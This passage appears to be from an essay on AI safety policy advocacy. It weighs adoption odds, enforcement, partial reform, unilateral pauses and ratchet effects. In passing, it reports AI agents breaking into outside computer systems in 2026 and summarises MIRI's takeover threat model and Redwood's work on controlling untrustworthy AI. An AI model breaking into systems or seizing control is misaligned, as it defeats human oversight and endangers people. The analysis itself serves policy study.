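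Legislatures can behave like the professor when they create an agency and never fund it. Suppose a licensing law would be worth 10 with a well-staffed agency and 0 with an unstaffed one, while a transparency law would be worth 6. If both bills were equally likely to pass, the advocate should recommend the licensing law only if the chance of proper staffing is above 60%.

The possibilist's objection has less force against an advocate than against the professor. The professor would be using his own failing as an excuse, whereas the advocate cannot make Congress fund anything and has to predict what it will do. An advocate choosing where to spend the year should therefore take into account the prospect that the licensing office will sit empty. The advocate can still consistently tell the legislators who write the budget that they ought to pass the licensing law and fund it, and saying so may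 make them slightly more likely to do so.

### Asking experts

One way to estimate a proposal's chances of adoption is to ask experts. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) did this in *Governing rapid technological change*, using a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that looks for disagreements about policy instead of pushing experts towards a single forecast. In April 2024 they invited 203 specialists in European AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, for a total of 29 people, since some answered both. Most were academics, EU policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profits. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one the second.

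One first-round question described robust global AI governance by the end of the decade, through treaties or international bodies such as the UN. Of those who answered, 86% rated this desirable or very desirable, and 28% rated it likely or very likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this difference a desirability–probability gap, and found a similar gap for citizens' participation in AI policy.

The 28% is the share of respondents who ticked one of the top two boxes on a five-point scale, not a 28% chance of adoption. The published percentages correspond to six people out of 22, with eight choosing the midpoint and eight choosing one of the two lower boxes. Scored from 1 to 5, the average answer was about 2.9, close to neutral, so the panel was less pessimistic than the gap suggests. The boxes also had no probabilities attached, so if every member had put the chance at 40%, all of them might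 have ticked "unlikely".

The gap shows that these experts were not simply predicting what they wanted, but it isn't evidence that good policies are unlikely because they are good. The panel was much less keen on severe limits on large AI models for safety reasons, which about half rated desirable, yet more than 80% of the answers rated the likelihood of such limits as neutral or unlikely. It is also unclear which kind of infeasibility the experts had in mind, because they were not asked how likely a treaty would be if the major governments tried to get one.

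Ratings of desirability have limits too. When the experts had to rank priorities against each other, citizens' participation came last, although several had praised it in their comments. People can call many things very desirable when they don't have to choose between them. In a conventional Delphi, experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers. Ojanen and colleagues gave the second round only general findings from the first and let new people join, so their experts did not revise their estimates in this way. Nobody can check the treaty forecast until 2030.

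### Counting past attempts

The record of past bills gives a starting estimate that depends less on anyone's mood. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, checked nearly 83,000 bills from the six Congresses since 2015 and identified 558 as AI-related. Fourteen of these (2.5%) had become law, and some others were still pending, so the final rate could be slightly higher. An advocate who knows nothing else about a federal AI bill should start near that figure, then raise the estimate if a committee chair sponsors the bill or lower it if the White House opposes it.

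Lobbying campaigns as a whole do better. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 lobbying issues in Washington. Policy had not changed on about 60% of them after four years. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, which should encourage a small organisation facing rich companies. Defenders of the status quo had the main advantage.

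The 2.5% is a share of bills, while the remaining 40% is a share of issues. One issue can produce a dozen competing bills, of which Congress passes at most one or two, and it may copy the text of a dead bill into a larger one that passes. The lobbying study also started from issues that had already attracted lobbyists, and it counted any change in policy, whichever side had wanted it. An estimate of whether Congress will do anything about AI incidents should start closer to 40%, and an estimate of whether a particular bill will pass should start closer to 2.5%.

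An advocate can't use either figure to detect the small differences in likelihood that decide whether an unlikely policy is worth backing. Among 558 similar bills, a true success rate of 1% would produce between five and six laws on average, and 2% would produce about eleven. Telling those rates apart would take hundreds of comparable bills, and there have never been that many bills to halt frontier AI development.

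### Simulating adoption

Le and colleagues also tested whether language models can predict which AI measures governments will adopt. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on adopted measures and the accuracy on failed ones, so blind guessing scores 0.50. A model given each measure's name and summary scored 0.80. Adding a dated list of the events that led up to the measure raised this to 0.89. A simple rule based only on the jurisdiction scored 0.86.

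Even the 0.80 may be too high, since the summaries revealed the outcome for most US bills. Given only the titles of 329 US bills, the three models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.55. Le and colleagues tried to keep outcomes out of the training data by using a model whose data ended in September 2021 and testing it on measures from 2024 onwards. But when asked directly about six facts from 2023 or later, it got four right. A clean test needs measures that failed after a model's training ended, and they could find only three. They have set aside 68 predictions on pending measures to score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

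An appendix describes an earlier system that comes closer to what an advocate wants. Language models played politicians, voters, companies and security agencies, each with its own incentives, and another model playing the government estimated the probability of adoption. Le and colleagues then multiplied that probability by an effectiveness score of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. They include this system only as a record of earlier work.

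| Measure | Simulated chance of adoption | Effectiveness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 82% | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Disclosure of election deepfakes | 72% | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Anti-discrimination audits | 55% | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Voluntary commitments by companies | 85% | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Licence for frontier models | 8% | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Broad liability for AI harms | 18% | 0.2 | 0.04 |

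Effectiveness here means whether a measure would work on its own problem, so the ranking is not advice to work on robocalls. A robocall ban and a frontier licence both score 0.8, although the ban addresses nuisance and fraud and the licence addresses possible catastrophe. On these numbers, the licence would rank higher for anyone who thinks its problem is a little over ten times as important.

The system's forecasts of adoption have been tested more than its forecasts of impact. Le and colleagues gave it neutral descriptions of 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, and it predicted 77% of the outcomes correctly. Its accuracy was 95% on cases where the incentives were clear and 66% on hard ones. It gave a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws a 27% chance, and the moratorium failed. But it gave a 35% chance to an anti-discrimination law in a state without a large AI industry, which passed, and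 a 62% chance to a ban on using algorithms to coordinate rents, which failed. Le and colleagues counted forecasts between 25% and 75% as correct when the outcome was partial or pending, so the 77% figure somewhat overstates the system's accuracy.

To check that the system was not just recalling the news, Le and colleagues invented eight measures in fictional countries, and the system correctly predicted all eight outcomes. They also reversed the main incentive in five real cases, and the prediction reversed each time. These checks make pure recall less likely. But they themselves wrote the "correct" answers for the fictional countries, so that test shows only that the system's predictions match their view of politics.

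The system is least useful for policies that are unlikely to be adopted. The table gives a frontier licence an 8% chance of adoption, while a sample policy brief from the same system gives such a licence a 4% chance. Using the lower estimate halves the policy's expected value.

### Whether modesty buys probability

Under the agenda-setter model's assumptions, a milder bill is always more likely to pass. Utah's HB 286 is a reason to doubt that milder bills always have good prospects, since it died after the White House called it "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would have required large AI developers to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if they ran popular chatbots that minors might use. It would have given companies 15 days to report a safety incident and whistleblowers the right to sue.

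New York's RAISE Act has a tighter reporting deadline, Illinois's law adds audits, and both passed. The three bills fared differently largely because of where legislators introduced them. Utah's Republican legislature had much more reason to care what a Republican White House thought than the Democratic legislatures of New York and Illinois did. The rule that used only a measure's jurisdiction scored high, which fits this pattern.

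"Unfixable" also implies that no amendment would have helped, and the White House was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to the same letter. The White House objected to a state regulating frontier AI at all, so a shorter list of duties would not have resolved its objection. In the model, the White House's ideal point was zero, so it preferred no law to even a mild one.

A risk of this kind makes every proposal less likely to pass, but it need not change how strict the proposal should be. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the deciding legislator will reject any AI law, and otherwise the earlier assumptions hold. A law at a strictness of 2 now has a 48% chance of passing instead of 80%, and a law at 5 has a 30% chance instead of 50%. The chance of passing falls by the same proportion at every level of strictness, so the best level does not change. An advocate facing this kind of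 opposition gains more from proposing the bill in another state than from making it less strict.

Modesty helps more when the objection is to a bill's cost. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht describes how both American parties quietly pass technical measures that few voters notice. He argues that this works only for cheap policies, because an expensive one gives either side a reason to publicise it, call it partisan and seek political advantage. Political damage matters here as well as money. A light reporting duty can hurt a legislator politically if her party's leaders associate it with the other side, as HB 286 shows. Leicht also doubts that renaming "AI safety" as "AI security" would reduce that damage while the demands stay the same.

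A small comparison by Le and colleagues supports part of this. They rated eleven real measures by how much the public cared about the issue and how much compliance would cost companies. All three measures with high public concern and low cost passed, and four of the five high-cost measures failed. An attempt to make companies' voluntary commitments binding also failed. Its cost was low, but public concern about it was only moderate. This is weak evidence, because Le and colleagues assigned the cost ratings themselves after the outcomes were known, and there were only eleven cases.

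Baumgartner's study offers less support for modest proposals. When policy changed on the 98 issues it covered, it usually changed substantially. Overcoming the defenders of the status quo takes so much effort that a large change may require little more than a small one. The sample could exaggerate this pattern, since a minor technical fix may pass without attracting any lobbyists and so never enter such a study.

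An advocate can also make concessions on timing without changing the final duties. In the sample brief for a frontier licence, phasing the licence in over three years and adding help for displaced workers raised the system's overall score from 0.03 to 0.19. Le and colleagues entered some of the numbers behind the score by hand, so the sixfold gain is only an illustration. Conceding on timing is still useful where companies object mainly to the speed of change.

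HB 286 may also be revived. In June its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so defying the White House did not end his career, although primaries depend on many issues. He will be in the Utah Senate in 2027 and could try again. The House's FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would void most of such a law, though its Democratic co-author's rewrite might spare it. Any forecast that HB 286 will not pass should therefore specify a time period.

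### Policy windows and the summer of 2026

A proposal's chances of adoption can also rise suddenly. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately: problems that get officials' attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds office. A *policy window* is a short period when all three come together and an advocate can attach a prepared solution to an urgent problem. If no solution is ready, the window may close before anyone writes one.

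The earlier simulation by Le and colleagues includes such a jump. It compares a licence for frontier training with a milder duty to report large training runs.

| Conditions | Licence | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a minor issue | 8% | 18% |
| Just after an AI attack on the power grid | 82% | 82% |
| High unemployment blamed on AI | 72% | 72% |
| Shrinking economy, with AI seen as a source of growth | 8% | 72% |
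| Before an election | 18% | 62% |

Under these assumptions, modesty raises the forecast likelihood of adoption by 64 percentage points in a recession and makes no difference after an attack. The exact figures deserve little trust, because ten forecasts contain only five different numbers, which suggests that the language model was reusing familiar figures. Le and colleagues treat the order of the forecasts and their shifts between scenarios as the result, rather than their exact levels.

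Events in the summer of 2026 tested this in practice, though the shock was smaller than an attack on the grid. AI agents broke into outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's. AI company employees then wrote a letter, and the heads of leading laboratories called for a slowdown. The problem stream was about as strong as it could be without a disaster. Some policies also seem to have been ready. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests they had been working on it beforehand.

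By December Congress had passed neither the Kill Switch Act nor any other new law that bound frontier developers. Illinois's audit law became law in July, but bills take months to pass, so the break-ins are unlikely to explain it. The data-centre moratoriums made more progress than any other strict proposal, but much of their support came from other worries.

In Kingdon's framework, no law passed because the political stream had not joined the other two. The president resisted new oversight, and the House had almost no working days left before the midterm elections. But this explanation can fit any result. If a law had passed, people would have said the window was open, and since none did, they can say it was closed. To use windows in a forecast, an advocate has to state beforehand what would count as one and what should pass during it. If the new Congress passes a binding frontier law in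 early 2027, the summer may have opened a window after all, but one that led to a law more slowly than the simulation implied.

The policy stream also had a weakness. The Kill Switch Act may not cover the breach that its sponsors cited, because it exempts structured testing. Advocates who prepare texts in advance, as Whittlestone recommends, could check each draft against several plausible incidents, including one that starts inside a company's own test.

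Waiting for an incident is a poor plan on its own. Leicht points out that disasters have helped other causes, as Three Mile Island helped opponents of nuclear power, but that the first serious AI accident could be a catastrophe, and little of the political system might be left to respond. The break-ins of 2026 show that smaller warnings can happen, which weakens his worry somewhat, but the lack of a federal law so far shows that a warning may not be enough.

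An advocate can still allow for windows by estimating a proposal's chances with and without one. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a window in the next three years. A licensing law might have a 30% chance of passing if a window opens and a 1% chance if not, or about 8% overall. A reporting duty might have a 60% chance with a window and a 15% chance without one, or about 26% overall. More than 90% of the licensing law's overall chance depends on a window, compared with 57% for the reporting duty. A group that wants licensing should therefore spend most of the years without a window drafting text and finding sponsors, while a group that wants a reporting duty has more reason to push for a vote now.

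## What a policy is worth if adopted

An advocate who scores the impact of a halt to AI development at 100 is usually thinking of the version in a white paper. Congress would vote on an amended version, and companies would be subject only to the parts that officials enforced, so only those parts would affect safety.

Suppose the white paper contains 20 equally valuable provisions, worth 100 together. If half survive amendment and officials enforce half of those, five are enforced and the policy is worth 25. A transparency bill would probably lose less of its value. If 90% survives amendment and officials secure 80% of what remains, a bill worth 10 on paper is worth 7.2 in practice.

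In the earlier example, a month's work was worth 1.0 if spent on the halt and 0.2 on the transparency bill. After adjusting for enforcement, the figures fall to 0.25 and about 0.14, so work on the halt is worth less than twice as much as work on the bill, down from five times as much.

### From white paper to statute

Political pressure affects which provisions legislators delete. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that a pause could pass only with the votes of people worried about jobs, inequality, the environment or the power of technology companies. These groups have bigger lobbies than safety advocates, so they would settle most disputes over the text. Congress might keep the pause but drop the ban on exporting chips, or restrict the release of new models while leaving companies free to use them internally. Sponsors facing an election would also be tempted to take a quick win and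 promise to deal with the hard parts later.

Bargaining may remove a policy's most valuable provisions. If four provisions are worth 50, 30, 15 and 5, losing the first two leaves half of the provisions but only 20% of the value.

Leicht opposes a pause in any form, and he is predicting how a coalition that has not yet fully formed would bargain. Amendments can also improve a bill. If a committee deleted the AI Kill Switch Act's exemption for structured testing, it would remove one of the two reasons the bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach.

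### From statute to practice

Few laws on frontier AI have been in force long enough for anyone to measure how well officials enforce them, but older laws on algorithms suggest that enforcement may be difficult. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools play a large enough part in hiring to fall under the law, so outsiders can't tell how many of the others were breaking it. Frontier AI laws cover only a handful of large companies, which are easier to watch, but regulators would still depend heavily on what those companies tell them.

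Rules that call for technical judgement are especially hard to enforce. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan depends on a US-China agreement and would limit new algorithms as well as computing power. A commenter on the project's *AI 2040* imagined how an American agency would cope.

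In the commenter's story, 50 of the agency's 200 staff joined because they care about fish near an ocean data centre. Academics report that an Indian model seems to have become smarter in a way the benchmarks miss. By the time officials have raised this with the Indian regulator, European and American companies have copied the technique. The president is busy with a war, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over a model that has done no visible harm. The commenter guessed that such rules could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and trusted governments more to control chips and chip factories.

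The story is invented, but an advocate can ask the same questions about a real draft: how many staff the agency will have, how fast it can act, and who will support it when a company or another government objects.

### Three shapes of value

The 25 in the first example depends on every provision adding the same amount. Other assumptions give very different results for the same law.

| How value builds up | A quarter of the provisions in force | Half in force | All in force |
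|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns (value rises with the square root of the share) | 50 | 71 | 100 |
| Proportional | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Threshold (only the full policy works) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The shape also determines how strict an advocate should make a proposal, as the expected-value calculation showed. The shape they expect depends on where they think the danger comes from.

People who expect diminishing returns tend to think much of the risk comes from neglect. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. He once thought that *misalignment*, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, would take deep new insights to solve. He now describes a list of about 40 measures, none especially hard, that would probably remove most of the problem. He has also become much less hopeful that companies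 will carry them out.

A law that made each AI company adopt the best practices its rivals already follow could bring a large benefit at a modest cost. Ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that assesses companies' risk management, give this view some support. The highest score for any company was 35%, and SaferAI calculated that a company adopting every best practice found across the industry would score 59%. However, the scores measure good practice, and nobody knows how much risk each point removes. The case is strongest for AI around human level, since the same measures might fail against a system far more capable than the people checking it.

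A policy's value is closer to proportional to its coverage when harm comes from many separate incidents. A reporting duty that covers twice as many companies should bring in roughly twice as many reports. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, took a similar view of misalignment in 2023, arguing that there was a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if safety efforts grew very little. He therefore described the available measures as a playbook, where people can use whatever helps, rather than a plan that fails unless several unlikely steps succeed.

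The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, makes the threshold case. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour, and MIRI holds that nobody knows how to give such a system the goals they want it to have. A system far more capable than humans would then probably have other goals. It might wipe people out to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of using the world for its own ends. Engineers could not learn from this failure, as they usually do, because nobody would survive it. The danger is the same whichever company or country builds the system.

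If all of this is right, audits and incident reports do not change the outcome if someone eventually builds superintelligence. MIRI's researchers therefore say the only acceptable answer to the risk of takeover is an international halt that lasts until people know how to proceed safely. One commenter on *AI 2040* with a similar outlook put the chance of extinction or lasting loss of control at 98% if the leading laboratories keep advancing as they have. This commenter thought regulating the research while letting it continue would barely lower that figure.

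The main dispute is whether developers can learn enough from weaker systems to make stronger ones safe. Someone who thinks developers can will value each extra month and safeguard, unlike someone who thinks the lessons stop applying once a system can overpower its makers.

Mild policies can have thresholds too. Advocates usually count screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences as a basic safeguard. But an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, so a law covering nine out of ten suppliers may achieve much less than 90% of the benefit.

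### Estimates of risk under Plans A to D

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, numerically estimated the value of four levels of effort. Under Plan D, which he considers close to the present situation, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to get safety measures adopted. Under Plan C, the leading company uses much of its lead over its rivals to work on safety. Under Plan B, the US government helps to gain more time, and under Plan A, a strong international agreement slows development.

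Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040* with Eli Lifland and four others. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) sets out Lifland's own estimates for similar plans. The table gives Greenblatt's and Lifland's estimates of the risk that misaligned AI takes over.

| Plan | Greenblatt, October 2025 | Lifland, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| D: race, with a little safety work | 45% | 75% |
| C: the leading company spends its lead on safety | 20% | 60% |
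| B: the US gains extra time and spends it on safety | 13% | 50% |
| A: verified international slowdown | 7% | 28% |

Each column is one person's judgement, and Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his exact figures. The two disagree about which step gains the most, as well as about the figures overall. For Greenblatt, moving from D to C removes 25 of the 38 percentage points that separate D from A, so returns clearly diminish after that. For Lifland, the same move removes 15 of 47 points, and the largest gain, 22 points, comes from the last step, to an international agreement. An advocate who trusts Greenblatt's figures has more reason to work on what companies do now, while Lifland's figures make a treaty look more valuable.

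By the summer of 2026, Greenblatt had raised his risk estimate for Plan A to about 19%, while his estimate for Plan D was still about 45%, though he was using somewhat different definitions. He said that much depended on how well governments carried out the plan. A near-ideal Plan A would have roughly half the risk. On these figures, a near-ideal Plan A would reduce risk by nine or ten percentage points more than an ordinary one, which is over a third of the roughly 26 points that separate Plan D from an ordinary Plan A.

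Neither column measures a law's effect. Plan C depends on a company whose leaders want to use their lead for safety work, so a law that forced the same delay on unwilling leaders might reduce risk less.

### Why a partial success can do harm

A partial version of a policy can be worse than useless, which none of the three shapes allows for. In *The General Theory of Second Best*, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster (1956) proved that when an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an efficient outcome, meeting all the others is, in general, no longer the best choice. An economy that meets more of the conditions may also do worse than one that meets fewer.

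Suppose one company sells a chemical. When it sells *q* tonnes, buyers will pay 10 − *q* dollars a tonne. Each tonne costs $2 to make and does $3 of damage to a river. The market has two faults, since the company is a monopoly and does not pay for the damage. Breaking up the monopoly would fix the first fault, and a pollution tax of $3 a tonne would fix the second. The net benefit to society is 5*q* − *q*²/2 dollars, counting the tax as money that stays within society.

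| Situation | Tonnes sold | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 4 | $12.00 |
| Competition, no tax | 8 | $8.00 |
| Monopoly with tax | 2.5 | $9.38 |
| Competition with tax | 5 | $12.50 |

Fixing both the monopoly and the pollution improves on the starting point, but fixing only one makes things worse. The monopolist restricts sales to keep the price up, which also limits the pollution. Introducing competition alone removes that limit, and a pollution tax alone cuts sales that were already too low.

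The theorem shows that partial reform is not necessarily better than none, though it does not imply that partial reform usually does harm. An advocate therefore has to work out which provisions depend on each other. An incident-reporting duty is useful whether or not the law also requires audits, whereas each reform in the table above depends on the other.

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan B, the US would sabotage China's AI programme to widen its lead, then slow down and use the extra time for safety. Politicians could easily keep the sabotage and drop the slowdown. According to Hamamoto, the project thinks this would keep the drawbacks of today's race while also concentrating power further and causing the two countries to escalate earlier.

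### A pause in one country

A pause that binds only American companies might also be worse than no pause. Leicht argues that money, chips and researchers would move abroad, and the work would continue where American voters and legislators had no say. He thinks the present situation is unusually fortunate because several private companies share the lead, democracies control most of the supply chain, and progress depends on large data centres that governments can find. A pause could end these conditions without stopping AI. A treaty would solve the problem in principle, but he expects Congress to pass a domestic pause, the easier step, long before diplomats finish negotiating one, and a single country that stayed out could become the new centre of development.

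Suppose an American pause is worth 100 if a treaty follows in time and −20 if none does. With *q* as the chance of the treaty, the value of the pause is

*100q − 20(1 − q) = 120q − 20*

This is positive if *q* is above about 17%. If the pause without a treaty were worth −100 instead, *q* would have to be above 50%. The dispute is therefore about how likely other countries are to join and how much harm is done if they do not.

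Supporters of domestic action have reasons to think the harm would be small, or that an American pause would help even on its own. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that it might be good to start with domestic rules and later expand them into an international agreement. Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, and they benefit when American algorithms leak, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, so export controls could slow other countries further. Leicht replies that supply chains would move over time and that developers could gather existing chips in other countries.

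Lifland's estimates also support domestic rules, at least for a short slowdown. He puts the risk of takeover at 55% under a plan in which such rules slow development by at least two months, with no treaty and no sabotage, compared with 75% in a full race.

Such a plan uses up part of the American lead, whereas an indefinite pause gives up all of it. If the lead were nine months, American companies could stop for six months and still be ahead, but not for three years. Leicht's objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause than a short one. But if MIRI's argument is right, a short pause would only postpone the disaster.

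A law could avoid some of the danger by starting the pause only once countries holding most of the world's AI chips have agreed to join. The Paris Agreement on climate change had a similar condition. It took effect after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of emissions, had joined, which happened within a year of its adoption. But American AI development would continue at full speed until enough countries agreed, and a few holdouts could prevent the pause from ever starting.

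### Whether a halt would be good

Some people who fear AI criticize even a worldwide, well-enforced halt to its development. The AI Futures Project prefers its Plan A, in which development continues slowly under supervision, to its Plan S, which stops it. It expects a shutdown agreement to collapse within a decade or so and the race to resume. Until then, safety researchers would have only older models to study. But the project also says that Plan S might turn out better, partly because it is simpler and harder for officials to botch.

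One commenter on *AI 2040* proposed making the halt last by destroying the chip factories and their equipment. Rebuilding the supply chain would take 10 to 20 years, so breaking the treaty would not immediately restart a race. A reply pointed out that computing power would then be so scarce that a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a real advantage. Another commenter objected that limits on data centres do not stop researchers from discovering algorithms that need far less computing power. Restricting what researchers may publish could slow such discoveries, but would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous the systems are.

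A halt would also delay AI's benefits. Suppose AI would bring medical advances that saved 5 million lives a year, and a halt postponed them by ten years. 50 million people would die whom those advances would have saved. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, the halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. Anyone who accepts the estimates in the table above would consider that easy to achieve, but someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% would think the halt did great harm. Counting future generations makes preventing extinction far more valuable, so a smaller reduction in risk would make up for the delay.

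Enforcing a halt would also give governments a great deal of power, since they would have to inspect data centres and decide who could use advanced chips. Leicht cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who warns that a pause by the United States alone would seriously damage Americans' rights and liberties. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten compared concentrating political power to solve AI to burning down a house to unclog a sink. But *AI 2040* warns that a race would also give a chief executive or a president the chance to become a dictator. A fair assessment would compare the power governments would gain from a halt with the power someone would gain without one.

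Mild policies can also do harm by giving false reassurance. Suppose officials and journalists who investigate AI companies would catch half of all dangerous models, and a new law requires audits that catch 40%. If the officials and journalists keep investigating, and what they miss is independent of what the auditors miss, together they catch 70%. If they see the audit certificates and stop investigating, only the auditors' 40% is caught, which is less than before the law, even though the auditors did their job. People who took a clean result from Illinois's narrow audits as proof that a model is safe would be making this mistake.

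### Acting without knowing the sign

An advocate who cannot tell whether a halt would be good still has to decide whether to campaign for one. Suppose the advocate thinks a halt has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −50. Its expected value is 40, so the advocate should still count it as valuable, but less than half as valuable as if it were certain to be good. The expected value would be negative only if the chance of the halt being good fell below a third.

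People who share a goal can check each other's estimates. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several well-meaning people who can each take the same action alone and who each misjudge its value by some random amount. The most optimistic of them will act, even if the others rightly think the action harmful. The need for a legislature's agreement gives some protection against this when the action is passing a law, but a single group can start a public campaign even if all the others advise against it. A group that alone thinks a campaign is worthwhile should therefore treat the others' disagreement as evidence against its own estimate.

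An advocate can also try to give the government the means to halt AI without asking it to use them yet. Suppose this subtracts 5 from the policy's value, and evidence then shows whether a halt would be good. If the government halted AI only when the evidence favored it, the value would be 60% of 100, minus 5, or 55. That is better than the 40 from committing now. But the evidence might come too late. If *t* is the chance that it comes in time, the value is 60*t* − 5, and waiting is better only if *t* is above 75%.

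Leicht would probably put *t* fairly high, because he thinks limits on computing power slow progress enough for governments to adjust as they go. *t* is much lower on MIRI's argument, because the first conclusive evidence could be the catastrophe itself. Two advocates who are equally unsure about a halt may therefore disagree about whether to wait.

They could still agree on some of the work. The AI Futures Project's September summary for policymakers recommends transparency, more AI expertise in government, tracking of AI chips, enforcement of existing export controls and research on verification. MIRI's researchers want governments to build the capacity to restrict or even halt dangerous development, so that they can act when the political will exists. Leicht's alternative to a pause begins with transparency, safety reporting, whistleblower protection and more government capacity to use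 the information. Someone who doubts all three could support transparency and government expertise without first deciding whether a halt would be good.

A power to shut models down is riskier, because a president could use it against a company he disliked. Anthropic's draft bill requires court approval, which would reduce that danger but slow the response in an emergency. The delay matters most to people who expect the least warning.

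## Whether small laws lead to larger ones

Some advocates support a transparency law mainly because they hope a stricter law will follow. The law's effect on later policy can matter more than its direct effect. In the earlier example, a transparency law lost all its value if it made a later halt ten percentage points less likely.

In a *ratchet*, each adopted step is hard to reverse and makes the next step easier. In *crowding out*, a small measure reduces support for a larger one. One law can have both effects, for example by training officials who could run a stricter system while persuading voters that a stricter system is unnecessary.

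### How a ratchet would work

In 2024, Trevor Levin, who worked on AI policy at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued for pursuing small wins. He thought the most effective lobbyists in Washington look for changes that do some good immediately and leave less to ask for later. Farm groups, for example, quietly make friends with everybody and collect more than $10 billion in subsidies every year, which he attributed to gradual gains. He also worried that radical demands make advocates look unreasonable. His main AI example of a small win was the requirement in President Biden's October 2023 executive order that companies tell the government about their largest training runs.

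Levin expected this reporting duty to make later rules easier. An office would collect the reports, and expanding an office and its legal authority is easier than creating them. Its staff would learn how to handle information about frontier models and explain it to the rest of the government. Eventually, people would take it for granted that the government should know such things.

The state laws have features that could work the same way. New York's RAISE Act lets officials write further rules without going back to the legislature, and California's SB 53, a transparency law from 2025, requires regular review of its definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

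Information could also slow the move from small laws to larger ones. Incident reports might alarm legislators, but if companies report almost nothing for three years, opponents will say that advocates exaggerated the danger. Under the state laws, most kinds of reportable incident involve actual death, injury or loss of property, so a near miss may go unreported.

Companies may stop resisting rules they already follow. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a safety framework and an incident team to comply with California's law, and could adapt them to New York's bill for another $1 million. New York's bill would then cost it a tenth of what it would have cost without California's law. The company may even want legislators to impose the same costs on its rivals. But a law that requires something different, such as licensing, could cost the company as much as ever, and the company would have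 a reason to oppose it, having already paid for another system.

Someone with long experience in Washington replied to Levin that Congress now passes few bills, and that these are mostly either sweeping laws or huge must-pass packages. Small proposals do get into those packages, so small federal laws could still lead to larger ones, but advocates would need to get each step into the right package.

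### How much time the ratchet needs

Levin accepted that his argument weakens if there is no time to build on the first win. In that case, an advocate should take even a 2% chance of getting the policy they think will work. But he thought five years would be long enough, because small gains in 2024 and 2026 would leave advocates better placed to get what they wanted by 2029.

Suppose the ratchet reaches licensing in three steps, each of which takes two years and has a 50% chance of success. It then produces licensing 12.5% of the time, provided there are six years available. An advocate who asks for licensing immediately has a 2% chance every two years, which comes to about 6% over six years, or 2% if there is time for only one attempt. On these numbers, the ratchet is the better choice if the chance of having six years is above about 23%. The calculation ignores the good that the early steps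 do themselves, which would favor the ratchet, and the chance that someone undoes them, which would count against it.

Trump undid Levin's example in January 2025, when he revoked Biden's order less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. The revocation ended the reporting duty. The office and its legal authority both depended on an order that the next president could cancel alone, though Levin had expected them to be hard to reverse.

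The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute at the same time as the order, to test models and develop standards. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute could not force companies to do anything, so they had little reason to want it closed.

CAISI might still become the office Levin had in mind. Under the bipartisan House draft of June 2026, companies would report critical safety incidents to CAISI, and its director could order extra audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If Congress passed something similar, it would expand an existing office instead of creating one. So far, the government has kept its expertise but lost the duty, a much weaker ratchet than Levin described.

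### How a small law can block a larger one

A small law can crowd out a larger one in at least three ways. Voters who hear that the government has passed an AI safety law may think it has dealt with the problem. Legislators have little time, and a committee that has just spent a year on one AI bill may not want to start another. The first law also makes the status quo more tolerable, so legislators can more easily reject the next proposal.

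David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested the first of these in experiments on climate policy, published in 2019. They asked people to imagine being policymakers and decide whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could also adopt a *nudge*, a mild measure that steers people's choices without restricting them. Under this nudge, electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants could adopt it with the tax or instead of it.

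In other versions, participants decided on both policies in a different order. The researchers also tried a retirement version, in which the nudge enrolled workers in a savings plan and the larger policy expanded Social Security, paid for by higher contributions.

| Experiment | Support without the nudge, or before deciding on it | Support with the nudge, or after deciding on it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first experiment | 70% | 55% |
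| Carbon tax described as costly, with an energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
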